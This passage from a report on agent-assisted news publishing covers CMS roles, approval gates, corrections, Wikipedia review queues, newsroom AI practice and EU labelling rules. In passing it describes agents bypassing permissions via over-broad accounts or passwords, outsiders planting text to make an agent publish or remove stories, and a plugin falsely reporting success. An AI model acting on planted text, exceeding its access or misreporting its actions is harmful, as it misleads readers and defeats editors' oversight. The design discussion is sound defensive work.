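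If this extra reading adds 30 seconds to every brief, utilisation rises from 80% to 90% and the average turnaround rises from 20 minutes to 45. The publisher can avoid most of this delay by using the approved headline everywhere and writing special versions only for important stories. If one brief in four gets a special version, the average turnaround is about 24 minutes.

### How WordPress and Drupal restrict publishing

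A content management system can enforce the final gate through roles, which determine what each account may do. WordPress, the most widely used content management system, has several built-in roles, and *Roles and Capabilities* in its documentation lists their permissions. Three of these roles matter most here.

| Permission | Contributor | Author | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and change own drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
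| Upload images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish | No | Own posts | Anyone's posts |
| Change own posts after publication | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change other people's posts | No | No | Yes |

A contributor can only submit a post for review. One site owner, rexxertt, reported that contributors on a new site could publish (*In Gutenberg, Contributor role can Publish articles*). Another user tried this on two installations and found that the "Publish" button changed to "Submit for Review" and the post became "Pending". The project closed the report as invalid. A publisher can run the same test with its agents' account in a minute.

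PublishPress, which makes WordPress plugins, notes that contributors can still edit or delete a post while it awaits review. A worker could therefore change the Santos brief while the editor is reading it, which is another reason for the review screen to show a saved copy.

Drupal, another free content management system, gives each page a state, such as "draft" or "published", and controls who may change that state. In its example, an author saves a draft and an editor publishes it. If the author later changes the page, readers keep seeing the published version until the editor approves the new one. Drupal creates a separate permission for each change of state, according to Drupalize.Me's *Overview Workflows and Content Moderation*. A publisher could let one account create drafts, another publish and a third take pages down.

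The default settings may not prevent an agent from publishing. Drupal CMS, a ready-made package built on Drupal, comes with an administrator role and a content editor role, and Drupal's *Content moderation & workflows* explains that both can publish. An agent given the content editor role, the less powerful of the two, can therefore still publish. To prevent this, the organisation has to create a new role that can only write drafts or submit them.

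Drupal also treats each translation as a separate item for approval, so a publisher that keeps the Portuguese source and the English brief together can approve one without publishing the other. However, a new translation starts from the published version of the source text, even if a newer version is waiting for approval. If a correction to the Portuguese text is still waiting, the worker will translate the old mistake.

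### Which account an agent should hold

In WordPress, the workers that write briefs should share a contributor account or have one each. They can then save and submit drafts, but can't publish, change live pages or upload pictures. An engineer could let them upload pictures, but WordPress normally gives an uploaded file a public web address immediately, even if the post is still a draft. It is safer to let the executor upload the approved picture.

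The website executor needs an account that can publish. An author account is enough if the executor creates a new post from the approved text instead of publishing the worker's draft. The executor can then publish and correct its own posts but, unlike an editor, can't change or delete anyone else's. Creating a new post also prevents a worker from altering the text between the executor's check and publication. On a Drupal site, an account with permission to publish can by default publish anything it can edit. Drupal's *Content Moderation Owner Permissions* describes an add-on that can limit the account to its own content.

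The human editor's account can bypass the executor too. If the editor publishes the draft directly in WordPress, the brief appears on the website without an approval record, and the other three executors never receive it. The editor should approve briefs on the review screen and keep the WordPress publishing account for emergencies.

Setup instructions can give an agent too many permissions. The WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents* (2026) explains how to connect agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets them use other software. Its sample settings log the agent in as the site's administrator. The article later recommends a dedicated account with limited permissions, especially on a live site. Engineers who copy the sample without changing the account will have an agent that can publish and delete anything.

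The same problem can arise when a person approves the connection in a browser. With one small WordPress plugin for agents, the agent then acts as the person who approved it, so if the editor approves the connection, the agent can publish whatever the editor can. The plugin also accepts an application password, a separate password for a program. *Agent Abilities for MCP* warns that this password works across the whole site and is limited only by the account's role. An agent with this password could bypass the plugin's own safeguards, including an optional mode that saves every post as a draft.

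An account role is a stronger approval gate than a confirmation request in a chat window. WordPress.com began letting agents create and change content in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026), the agent describes each change and waits for confirmation, and new posts start as drafts. But according to Anthropic's *WordPress*, site owners can now choose whether the agent asks before every change or proceeds without asking. Under either setting, an agent using a contributor account can't publish, because WordPress.com enforces the account's role.

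Roles protect the site only if every route to publication checks them. Amir (2026), in *Agent Abilities for MCP*, describes two faults in the same plugin. When a user asked for a draft, the plugin published the post and reported success. It also did not treat scheduling as publishing, so a contributor could publish a post by giving it a future date. Amir, who develops the plugin, fixed both faults in July 2026. Only about ten sites use it, but other connectors could have the same faults, so a publisher should test scheduling and status changes as well as the "Publish" button.

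### Scheduled briefs that events overtake

Suppose the editor approves the Santos brief at 17:00 for the next morning's 06:00 newsletter. At 22:00 the union and the port authority reach a deal. The approval record still matches the text, but the brief is now wrong.

Each approval should have an expiry time that suits the story. Approval for a brief about a strike in progress might last two hours, and approval for one about last year's trade figures might last two days. If a brief is due to be published after its approval expires, the editor has to review it again. That is hard to arrange at 05:30, so the publisher could leave developing stories out of the morning newsletter unless an editor is working then.

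A worker can also search for newer reports shortly before publication and hold any brief they contradict. It doesn't need approval for this, because holding an unpublished brief does little harm and the editor can release it later. It shouldn't rewrite and publish the brief itself. If the newsletter has 20 briefs and the worker holds two, the software should send the other 18, so the template has to work with missing items.

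The executor should hold the schedule. If it hands the brief to WordPress at 17:00 with a publication time of 06:00, WordPress will publish it without rechecking the approval record, even if the editor withdrew approval at 22:00. The same applies to newsletter and social media services that have their own timers. The executor should instead wait until 06:00, check the record, and send the brief only if it is still approved. If a service has to receive its material in advance, the executor must be able to cancel it there.

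### Urgent news when the editor is away

While the editor is at their desk, an urgent brief can go to the front of the queue. It still waits for the review in progress, but if urgent briefs are rare, it gets a decision in about seven minutes on average instead of 20.

The harder case is an explosion at the port while the editor is at lunch. The production manager should call the second editor immediately instead of waiting the usual half hour. That editor needs a review screen that works on a phone and shows the source beside the brief. If neither editor answers, the brief should wait. A publisher of translated briefs is rarely first with a story, because another newsroom has already reported it, so half an hour's delay usually does it less harm than a false report of deaths would.

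Some urgent news is predictable. If the union votes on a deal at 13:00, the editor can approve two briefs before lunch, one for each result. The production manager then confirms the result against a source the editor has named, and the executors publish the matching version. The manager decides only a question of fact, because the editor has already approved every word. If neither version covers the result, the publisher still needs an editor.

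Giving an agent the editor's password for emergencies would be a mistake. The agent would have the editor's access at all times, and an outsider could get it to use that access with a source text labeled urgent.

### Corrections and withdrawals

If 2% of briefs contain a serious error and the editor catches 60% of those errors, the publisher sends out about four a week. Each may have gone to the website, the newsletter, the app and social media. Correcting only the web page would leave the error in the other three, and some of their readers would never see the correction.

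The executors should therefore save the location of everything they publish, such as the web address, the identifier of the social media post and the newsletter issue. When someone reports that the unpaid wages cover two weeks and not two months, the correction can follow these steps:

1. The editor withdraws the original approval, so the executors cancel scheduled copies and stop retrying failed ones.
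2. A worker finds every published version and drafts a correction for each channel.
3. The editor compares the drafts with the source and approves them together.
4. Each executor carries out its part and reports whether it succeeded.
5. The production manager closes the correction once all four channels have either succeeded or have a recorded reason why they can't.

The correction differs by channel. The website and the app can show the corrected text with a note. On social media, the publisher can delete the post or reply to it. The newsletter correction has to go in the next issue, or in a separate email if the error could harm someone.

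Drupal suits corrections because the old page can stay live while the editor reviews the new version. However, according to its documentation, the wrong settings for the "Needs review" state can make the published page unavailable during the review. On WordPress.com, a change to a published post is visible immediately, so the worker should prepare the correction elsewhere and only the executor should edit the live page.

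Withdrawals need a faster route. If a brief names the wrong person as a suspect, any staff member on duty should be able to take it down and tell the editor afterwards. On WordPress.com, a deleted post stays in the trash for 30 days, so staff can restore it if they were wrong. Agents shouldn't be able to take down live pages. A company that disliked a true story could plant a false denial where an agent would read it, and the agent might remove the story.

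The publisher should practise withdrawing a page before it needs to. A Drupal user, joachim, found no way to directly archive a published page that had a newer draft. The only workaround joachim saw was to publish a new version and archive that. An editor in a hurry might publish an unfinished draft to take the page down. The default workflow in Drupal's documentation from December 2025 still allows archiving only from the published state. Engineers can prevent the problem by also allowing a move from draft to archived.

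### The completed gate table

For the publisher of 12 briefs an hour, these choices lead to one regular human approval per brief, with further decisions only for exceptions.

| Stage | What software does without asking | What a person decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Agents start stories that fit the written rule | The editor decides on stories outside the rule | The agents skip the story |
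| Research | Agents read public sources and save notes | The editor approves messages to outsiders | The agents continue without the reply |
| Draft | Workers write the brief and any channel versions | Nothing | The work continues |
| Fact-check | A worker compares the draft with the source and marks problems | Nothing yet; the editor sees the results later | The work continues |
| Edit | Agents suggest cuts and apply house style | The editor makes any changes | The brief stays in the queue |
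| Legal check | An agent flags risky briefs | A lawyer decides on flagged briefs | The brief stays unpublished |
| Final gate | The software shows all versions beside the source | The editor approves the text, pictures, audience and permitted times | The manager calls the second editor; the request expires after two hours |
| Schedule | The executor chooses a permitted time, and a worker can hold the brief | The editor decides on other times and on held briefs | The brief stays unpublished |
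| Publish | The website executor checks the record and publishes | Nothing new | The executor blocks the brief if the check fails |
| Distribute | The other three executors do the same for their channels | The editor decides on any new wording, picture or audience | That channel goes without the new version |
| Correct | A worker finds every copy and drafts the corrections | The editor approves them together | The manager calls the second editor |
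| Withdraw | The executors remove or cancel every copy they can | Any member of staff on duty can order it | The manager calls the second editor |

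## What publishers and Wikipedia show about review before publication

Since 2008, some language editions of Wikipedia have held certain edits until a volunteer approves them, and they publish figures on the queues. Newsrooms that use AI release fewer figures, but several have described who approves what.

### How Wikipedia holds edits for review

On most of Wikipedia, a change appears as soon as someone saves it. German Wikipedia was the first edition to hold some changes back, using software called Flagged Revisions, or FlaggedRevs. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes how it usually works. Edits by trusted contributors appear immediately. Edits by untrusted contributors, who have new accounts or none, wait in a queue while readers keep seeing the last approved version. A volunteer with review rights can approve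 the edit, undo it, or publish a changed version.

Contributors with accounts gain trust automatically, which on German Wikipedia takes at least 300 edits and 30 edit comments. About two dozen editions adopted the software before the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, stopped new installations in 2017.

English Wikipedia decided it had too few volunteers to review edits to every article. It uses the same software, under the name "pending changes", mainly on seldom-edited articles that attract vandalism. In February 2026, its guideline on reviewing pending changes listed 8,201 reviewers and 822 administrators who could approve edits, and no pages were waiting. On Wikipedia's pending changes backlog template, 18 waiting pages count as a very high backlog.

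The English review is also narrow. Reviewers look for vandalism, libel, copyright violations and other obvious problems, but under the guideline, they aren't responsible for whether an edit is correct. An editor at the news publisher who applied this standard would approve a brief that reported two months of unpaid wages as two years.

### How long the edits wait

*Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) compiles the waiting times that 11 Wikipedia editions report. The table shows five of them.

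| Edition | Median wait | 5% wait longer than |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 170 days |

According to the 2022 study, German Wikipedia had 19,994 reviewers, about eight times as many as Russian Wikipedia's 2,422, but its median wait was more than 150 times shorter. The queueing formula predicts this kind of gap when one queue has spare capacity and the other is close to its limit. The two editions also receive different numbers of edits, and many people with review rights may seldom use them, so the comparison can't show how many reviewers an edition needs.

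Even when the median wait for review is short, some edits can wait for days. On 29 June 2024, German Wikipedia's page review statistics showed a median wait of 29 minutes for edits by users who hadn't logged in. The average was almost 27 hours, and 5% waited more than three and a half days. Articles still in the queue had been waiting for nearly 13 days on average.

One contributor quoted in the 2024 study suggests a reason. Some volunteers skim recent changes across hundreds of articles, while others closely follow a few subjects they know. If the first group misses an edit to an obscure article, the second group may never look at it. The publisher can avoid this by having its software choose the next brief, usually the oldest, because an editor who picks from a list may keep putting off the difficult Korean court report.

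Finnish Wikipedia handles much of its review backlog with a bot that approves edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Rewriting PendingChangesBot from PHP to Python* describes a project to rewrite the bot.

### What changed in 17 editions

In their 2022 study, Tran and colleagues compared the 12 months before and after each of 17 Wikipedia editions switched on FlaggedRevs. They counted edits that someone later undid and checked whether readers could have seen them first. Because the editions differ greatly in size, they express each change as a number of standard deviations, based on how much that edition's monthly figures normally vary.

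| Contributors | Change in rejected edits that readers could see | Change in all edits submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Without accounts | −1.78 | −0.63 |
| With accounts, first edit | −1.76 | About 0 |
| With accounts, returning | −0.35 (not significant) | −0.29 (not significant) |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.32 (not significant) |

The system hid far more bad edits from readers, but the quality of contributors' edits didn't improve. The share of edits that were undone didn't change significantly in any group. A separate analysis of nearly two million new contributors found that they were slightly less likely to return. The drop was about 2% among those with accounts whose first edit was rejected by reviewers.

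People without accounts also seem to have contributed less. The study's text says this drop misses its stricter significance threshold of 0.00625, but its table gives a p-value of 0.003, which meets it. For the other groups, the method could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so smaller losses could have gone undetected. Every edition in the study adopted the system, so there was no group without it for comparison.

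The large drop in visible bad edits is partly built into the design, since readers can't see an edit that a reviewer undoes before it is published. The measure also misses errors that nobody noticed. If a reviewer approved a false date and nobody corrected it, the study would count it as a good edit. The results show that review kept bad edits from readers, but not what share of factual errors reviewers caught.

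### Why the system stopped spreading

For the 2024 study, Tran and colleagues read 67 documents, mostly long discussions among Wikipedia's volunteers, and interviewed seven people who knew the system. Some objections would also apply to a publisher, but others were specific to Wikipedia, such as the complaint that a class of reviewers would create a hierarchy on a site anyone can edit.

Wikipedia's volunteers never agreed on what approval meant. Some reviewers checked only for vandalism, while others demanded good sources and good writing. A publisher with two editors could have the same disagreement without noticing, because both would click the same button. The publisher needs written criteria, and the approval record should say which version the editor used.

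An edit awaiting review can also delay better edits made after it. If someone without an account changes an article and a trusted contributor then corrects a different sentence, readers see neither change until a reviewer approves the first. Articles on current events can become badly out of date this way. On the publisher's website, a pending change to a live brief could delay a correction to the same page, so the software should let the editor approve the correction alone.

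Some small Wikipedia editions asked to show unreviewed edits by default because they couldn't review them quickly enough. This kept readers up to date but gave up most of the protection. One volunteer was maintaining the review software, and a member of the Wikimedia Foundation's moderation tools team couldn't find the data behind the foundation's decision to stop new installations. Colleagues told him there was a feeling that the system was bad. If the publisher never measures its own approval step, its managers may also end up making decisions based on a feeling.

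### Which lessons apply to agents

The main result of the 17-edition study probably also applies to agents, because holding a text for review doesn't improve the next one. The publisher's agents would keep leaving out the port authority's reply until someone changed their instructions. FlaggedRevs doesn't notify contributors when a reviewer rejects their edits. The publisher can do better by sending the editor's reason back to the worker and storing it for the engineers.

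Trust based on a count of past edits works less well for agents than for people. Agents producing 12 briefs an hour would reach German Wikipedia's threshold of 300 in 25 hours. A person with 300 sound edits will probably continue in the same way, but a new model or prompt can suddenly change an agent's work.

A wait for review might discourage newcomers, but it won't discourage agents. The queue therefore loses the natural limit it has when people tire of waiting and stop contributing, and agents will keep submitting briefs until someone stops them.

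A light check is also less risky for Wikipedia than for the publisher. Thousands of people may read an article after its approval, and any of them can fix a mistake, which newsletter subscribers can't do.

### A summer reading list of invented books

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a special section called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer". It included a reading list of 15 books, two-thirds of which didn't exist, according to Vice. The authors were real, but Isabel Allende, for example, had never written a book called *Tidewater Dreams*. Fortune (2025) reported that the section also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

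The section came from King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and hadn't double-checked the output, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Fictional fiction* (2025). King Features fired him.

404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* reports that Victor Lim, a vice president at the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said nobody there had reviewed the section. The company hadn't reviewed earlier inserts from King Features either. In a longer quotation on Willison's blog, Lim says that the material came from a newspaper publisher and that his company had made a false assumption about it. Buscaglia told NPR that newspapers trust the content they buy to be accurate, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*.

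It is unclear whether an editor at King Features or anyone at the Inquirer checked the list. Either way, the Sun-Times had no way to tell a checked section from an unchecked one. If it had required an approval record with each purchase, a missing record would have been a reason to hold the section.

A buyer can usually catch material that is mostly wrong by checking a small sample, without repeating the whole review. If ten of the 15 books were invented, looking up two titles at random would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. A sample that small usually misses isolated errors. With only one invented book on the list, the chance of finding it would have been 13%.

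The publisher of briefs could be the seller or the buyer in such a sale. If other websites buy its briefs, a mistake by its editor appears on all of them, so it should tell the buyers what the editor checks and send them every correction. If it buys finished briefs from an agency, it should find out what the agency's review covers before letting those briefs skip its own review.

Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, also considered it unacceptable that the newspaper hadn't told readers the section came from outside its newsroom. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* quotes her statement.

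### Who signs off in newsrooms that use AI

The most detailed figures come from Norway. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes two newspapers owned by Schibsted Media. At VG, the country's largest newspaper, one model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the remaining suggestions and, in some setups, an editor does too.

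At Bergens Tidende, reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and a model writes a short version of each. The reporter checks the short version first, which takes between a few seconds and two minutes, and an editor then spends another minute or two on it. About one in ten of the model's versions needs a fix, usually because of clumsy grammar or a missing main point. A reporter takes three to five minutes to write a short version by hand.

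These are one editor's estimates, since none of the newsrooms had measured the time. Trattner also discloses that Schibsted and Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre he directs. Still, he convincingly explains that the checks are quick because the reporter has just written the full story and already knows what the short version should say.

The publisher of translated briefs has no such person, because the reporter who covered the strike works for a Brazilian news agency. Its editor has to learn the story from the source, so four minutes is more realistic than a few seconds. The editor also gets 96 briefs a day, while Bergens Tidende's reporters share 20 short versions.

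At the Plain Dealer, a Cleveland newspaper, reporters and an editor both check AI-drafted articles. According to the Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer*, the Plain Dealer's newsroom has 71 people, down from about 400 in the late 1990s. Each AI-drafted article ends with a note that staff reviewed it. The Plain Dealer's editor says stories that AI produces from its reporters' podcasts drew more than 10 million page views in a year, but page views don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed.

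In late 2025, Business Insider began a month-long trial of AI-generated stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". The stories include obituaries of chief executives, short political items and reports on lottery jackpots. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that human editors oversee them. This could mean that an editor approves every story, or that editors set the rules and watch the results.

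Reports built from structured data are the most likely to be published without individual approval. Straight Arrow's *These newspapers are using reporters’ names on AI-written articles* gives The Associated Press's corporate earnings reports and sports box scores as examples of routine AI content, but does not specify whether an editor approves each one.

| Newsroom | What AI produces | Who checks it before publication |
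|---|---|---|
| VG | Headlines, search terms and other details | A second model, the journalist and sometimes an editor |
| Bergens Tidende | Short versions of finished stories | The reporter, then an editor |
| The Plain Dealer | Whole articles from reporters' material | Reporters and an editor |
| Business Insider | Short news items | Editors oversee them; individual approval unclear |
| The Associated Press | Earnings reports and box scores | Individual approval unclear |

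Skipping individual approval makes more sense for box scores than for the publisher's briefs. An editor can approve a fixed template once, and ordinary code can check that the goals add up to the final score, but not whether a 150-word brief treats both sides of a strike fairly. With a template, though, a wrong number in the data feed goes straight into the report.

News publishers' public policies tend to require more than general "oversight". *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares public documents from Reuters, the BBC and The Guardian. Reuters requires journalists to verify all AI-generated content before publication, and the BBC requires human review and clear labels. The Guardian limits AI to supporting tasks such as transcription. These documents show what the organisations promise, which may differ from what happens when staff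 are busy.

A byline doesn't reliably identify the reviewer either. Straight Arrow, citing The Wrap, reports that the newspaper company McClatchy has used AI to repackage published stories under the original reporters' names, even when those reporters had no part in the new version. An approval record should name the person who read the text.

### When EU law requires an AI label

Skipping a review can also change what publishers covered by the European Union's AI Act have to tell readers. Under Article 50(4), anyone who publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public about matters of public interest has to disclose that AI produced or altered it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. PPC Land warns that publishers who fail to label such text risk 3% of their turnover.

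The law makes an exception for text that has gone through "human review or editorial control" (the Act's wording, as quoted by Pinsent Masons) if a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. An editor's approval alone is therefore not enough.

In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on applying Article 50. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines define public interest broadly, including politics, justice, public health and financial developments open to public debate. A strike at a major port would almost certainly qualify. The guidelines define the exception more narrowly. Human review must be substantive, not cursory, and a material change by AI after approval cancels the exception.

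This favours the layout in which the editor reads every brief. The publisher can cite the four minutes of reading as evidence of review, and the executor blocks any text that changed after approval. If a worker cut "what their union says are" after approval and the brief was still published, it would probably be inaccurate and no longer qualify for the exception.

Automated review doesn't count as human review, however well the reviewer performs. Three briefs an hour would go out without human review if the publisher let a rule skip a quarter of them, and nearly ten would if the editor read only the fifth that a model flags. Labelling the unread briefs is safer given the Commission's strict reading, although the Act accepts human review "or" editorial control, and a publisher could argue that it keeps control because an editor wrote the rule and reads a sample. The label has to be clear and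 reach readers no later than the brief, so the executors need to add it on all four channels.

A quick check like English Wikipedia's would be poor evidence of substantive review, and so would approving 12 briefs with one click after glancing at the headlines, even if the software recorded the editor's name for each one.

The approval record needs a few additions to support the exception. The table is a practical reading of the conditions, not an official list.

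| What the publisher may have to show | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| A person reviewed this text | The reviewer's name and role, and the hash of the approved text |
| The review was substantive | The source and check results on the screen, the written criteria, the times when the review began and ended, and any edits |
| AI made no material change afterwards | The hash of every published version, with a new approval for any changed wording |
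| Someone holds editorial responsibility | The name of the responsible person or company at the time of publication |
| Readers got a label when the exception didn't apply | The wording of the label and the channels that carried it |

A decision after two seconds is strong evidence of a cursory check, but a decision after four minutes may not reflect a careful one, since the editor could have been on the phone with the brief open. Results from planted errors would help show how carefully editors check.

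The publisher also has to keep the record for as long as agents can change the page. If an agent rewrites archived headlines a year later to attract more search traffic, the original approval doesn't cover the new headlines, so an editor has to review them or the pages need a label.
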